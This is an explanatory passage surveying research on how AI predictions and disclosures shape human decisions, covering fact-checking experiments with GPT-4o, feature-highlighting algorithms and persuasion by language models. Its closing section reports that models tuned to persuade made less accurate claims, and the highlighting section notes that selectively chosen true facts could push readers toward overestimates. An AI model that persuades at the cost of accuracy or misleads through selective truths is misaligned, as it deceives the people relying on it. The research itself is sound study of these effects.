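In both experiments, a computer sent the messages and always followed the stated policy. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) used people as both senders and receivers. They varied how firmly senders could commit and whether senders could lie or only withhold information.

The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under these two rules. Senders who can lie should reveal more with commitment, because nobody would believe them without it. Senders who can only withhold information should be able to reveal less, because without commitment they would end up disclosing everything, like Grossman's seller.

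Participants generally reacted to commitment in the predicted directions. But some senders took too little account of their power to commit, revealing too much when they could only withhold information and too little when they could lie. As a result, receivers learned more when information was verifiable, even where the theory predicted no difference. This suggests that a rule against false statements can help users even when a company is already bound by its policy.

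### Choosing when fact-checkers see an AI's prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is the most complete application to AI, and it considers a designer who wants people to decide correctly. An AI system estimates the probability that a statement is true, and a person can also investigate the statement. For each statement, the designer can use the AI's verdict automatically, show the person the AI's estimate and let her decide, or let her decide without it. The designer can also disclose the estimate in a vaguer form, such as "likely true".

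There are far too many possible policies to test one by one. The researchers therefore measure a single curve, V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI tells them the probability of truth is x. They call V a *sufficient statistic* because the designer needs to know nothing else about how people think. The method has five steps:

1. Adjust the AI's estimates so that they are accurate on average. Of the statements it rates at 70 percent, for example, 70 percent should be true.
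2. Show people these estimates for a sample of statements and record how often they are right at each value of x. This gives V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of simply using the AI's verdict, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automate wherever the AI alone does better.
4. Check whether combining several estimates into one vaguer message would raise average accuracy. This is concavification again, but the AI doesn't know the truth, so the designer can blur its estimates but can't make them more certain. If V is convex, blurring never helps.
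5. Use V to predict the accuracy of the chosen policy, and then test it on new people.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the message is worded. When they see "70 percent", they must be equally accurate whether the AI rated the statement at exactly 70 or the message covers equal numbers of statements rated at 50 and 90. The method doesn't require people to be Bayesian, because V already includes the effects of their mistakes.

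### What the fact-checkers did

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults each judge whether 30 statements were true, with an AI's estimate in view. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based database in which about 65 percent of statements are true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. Participants could look things up online, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

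People were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 percent, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI rated a statement at 50 percent, its verdict was no better than chance, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI's estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better to copy it. The curve was approximately convex, so making the estimates less precise wouldn't help. The best policy was therefore to automate the statements the AI was confident about and show people its exact estimate for the rest.

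In September 2024, each person in a new group judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The next table compares their accuracy with the predictions from July. For the policy in the third row, the prediction is the accuracy measured in July.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the estimate in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide the estimate in the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
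| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, almost entirely because people handled the uncertain cases themselves. Showing them the AI's estimate in those cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. But when people had to make every decision, seeing the estimate raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. A message with only three possible values did just as well as the exact number.

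The largest prediction error was for people who worked without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the method's main assumption. The error is small compared with the differences between good and bad policies, and the policies that mattered most ranked as predicted.

### Too much confidence in their own judgment

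People might ignore good advice because they distrust the AI or because they trust themselves too much, and we can't tell which from their accuracy alone. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared people who saw the AI's estimate with people who didn't, to work out how informative each person's own evidence was and how much weight they gave it.

They describe the result with a simple formula. If both sides start from even odds,

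odds in her final belief = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from her own evidence)^c.

A Bayesian with two independent sources gives the AI's prediction a weight of b = 1 and her own evidence a weight of c = 1. The participants used b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. Suppose the AI predicts a 20 percent chance that a statement is true, and a person's own evidence suggests 70 percent. Bayes' rule gives 37 percent, so she should call the statement false. With the participants' weights, she arrives at 56 percent and calls it true.

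Other results support the same conclusion. Of the statements that participants in July said were certainly false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimate that participants would have been 1.7 points more accurate if they had given their own evidence the correct weight, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they had given the AI the correct weight.

An earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse, with b = 0.26 and c = 0.87. The radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but largely disregarded the AI. In the example, they would reach 59 percent and make the same mistake as the fact-checkers. But telling people that the AI is more reliable than they think would address only the radiologists' error. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more. This is only a guess, because the comparison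 rests on two groups doing quite different tasks.

### Whether the AI made people lazy

An AI's prediction can also lower accuracy by discouraging people from looking for evidence. Participants who saw the AI's estimates used outside sources for 63 percent of statements and spent about 45 seconds on each statement, compared with 69 percent and 48 seconds for those who didn't see them. They cut back most when the AI was confident, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50 percent.

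This had little effect on how good their own evidence was. The only clear decline was for statements that the AI rated below 25 percent, where a person's own evidence was 2.7 points less likely to point the right way. In a study by Dell'Acqua, more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40 percent, and people did better with a less precise AI. In such a case V would no longer be convex, and a benevolent designer should sometimes withhold the AI's information. The theory of the well-meaning recommender allows for this, but only an experiment can show whether it applies to a particular task.

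### A better AI and a different designer

Once V is known, the designer can estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4 percent of the statements correctly when it could search the web. With this model, the best policy leaves 13.9 percent of statements to people, down from about 45 percent with GPT-4o. Its accuracy is 86.7 percent, only 0.3 percentage points higher than the model's own. If people saw this model's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would drop to 83.0 percent.

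These figures are based on the assumption that people would treat the newer model's estimates as participants treated GPT-4o's in 2024. People who have since used much better systems might defer more. The model's true accuracy is probably also higher than 86.4 percent, because the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked.

The method works for any goal the designer can measure. If the goal is to get people to follow the AI, whether or not it is right, the best message is a plain recommendation of "true" or "false". A shop could record how often people buy at each stated probability that a product suits them. It could then use that curve to choose what to tell them, as Yu and colleagues' seller did with a neural network. Agarwal and colleagues leave for future research the cases where the designer and the person want different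 things.

### Highlighting a few facts

An assistant that summarizes a job application or a house listing usually picks out a few facts rather than giving a probability. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that can show only a limited number of facts about a case and is designed to give the reader an accurate picture of all the facts, including those it leaves out. A *sophisticated* reader knows the algorithm's rule and also learns from its choice of facts. A *naive* reader takes the facts at face value and fills in the rest with averages.

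Suppose a house may need a small repair that costs 1 (in thousands of dollars) and a large one that costs 9. Each is needed half the time, independently of the other. The algorithm can report on only one of them. It reports on the small repair if the total cost is odd and on the large one if the total is even:

| Small repair | Large repair | What the algorithm reports | Naive reader's guess for the other repair |
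|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Large repair: 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | Small repair: 1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 9 | Small repair: 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | Large repair: 9 | 0.5 |

A sophisticated reader can always work out both costs. If she reads that the small repair costs 0, she knows that the total is odd, so the large repair must cost 9. A naive reader who sees the same report learns nothing about the large repair. Her average loss, measured by squared error, is 10.25. If the algorithm always reported on the large repair, her loss would fall to 0.25, but the sophisticated reader's would rise from 0 to 0.25. The difference between the naive reader's losses under the two reporting policies grows without limit as the large repair becomes more expensive.

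Guo and Spiess also give an example in which a rule designed for naive readers leaves sophisticated readers with an avoidable loss. If each of two repairs costs either 0 or 9, an algorithm that always reports on the first leaves every reader with a loss of 20.25. A sophisticated reader would lose nothing if the algorithm reported on the first repair when the two costs were equal and on the second when they differed. The naive reader's loss would still be 20.25, so a designer could help the sophisticated reader without making anyone worse off.

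A naive reader is sometimes better off with no facts at all. Suppose a house has fault A, fault B or neither, each with a probability of one third. If it has neither, and an algorithm truthfully tells her "there is no fault A", she raises her estimate of the chance of fault B from 33 to 50 percent. Her total error would be smaller if the algorithm told her nothing.

Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if every fact is a yes-or-no answer and the algorithm can show only one. For naive readers, a computer can try every small set of facts and keep the best. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers, who gain from simple rules such as "show whatever is most unusual about this case". Sophisticated readers do at least as well with those rules.

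A simulation tested this approach with survey data on 1,521 homes near Minneapolis. For each home, the algorithm chose up to ten facts for a simulated naive reader, who then estimated the home's price and other features. The reader's estimates were more accurate with these facts than with all 43 facts other than the price. This is possible because the algorithm has access to the price and can choose facts that lead the reader toward it. An algorithm designed to make the reader overestimate the price could use the same technique without making any false statements. The simulation had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether real readers are closer to the naive type or the sophisticated one.

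### Persuasion without a guarantee of truth

In all the experiments where a computer was the sender, people could rely on the information it gave them. The urns contained the balls on display, the inspections had the stated error rates, and the AI's estimates were accurate on average. People have no such guarantee in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how trying to persuade people affects the accuracy of language models. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

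Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The most effective methods led the models to pack their messages with information. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A model that makes many more claims may get more of them wrong, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

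These experiments did not test optimal signaling. No signaling policy was announced, participants had no known prior from which to calculate a correct posterior, and the outcome was a change of opinion on questions that often have no right answer. But the experiments are relevant to the assumption that the receiver knows how the sender's messages relate to the truth. A reader who takes a detailed answer as a sign of careful research will trust it more, even if the training that made it detailed also made it less reliable. She could correct for this only if she knew how often such answers are wrong, which she can't learn from the conversation.
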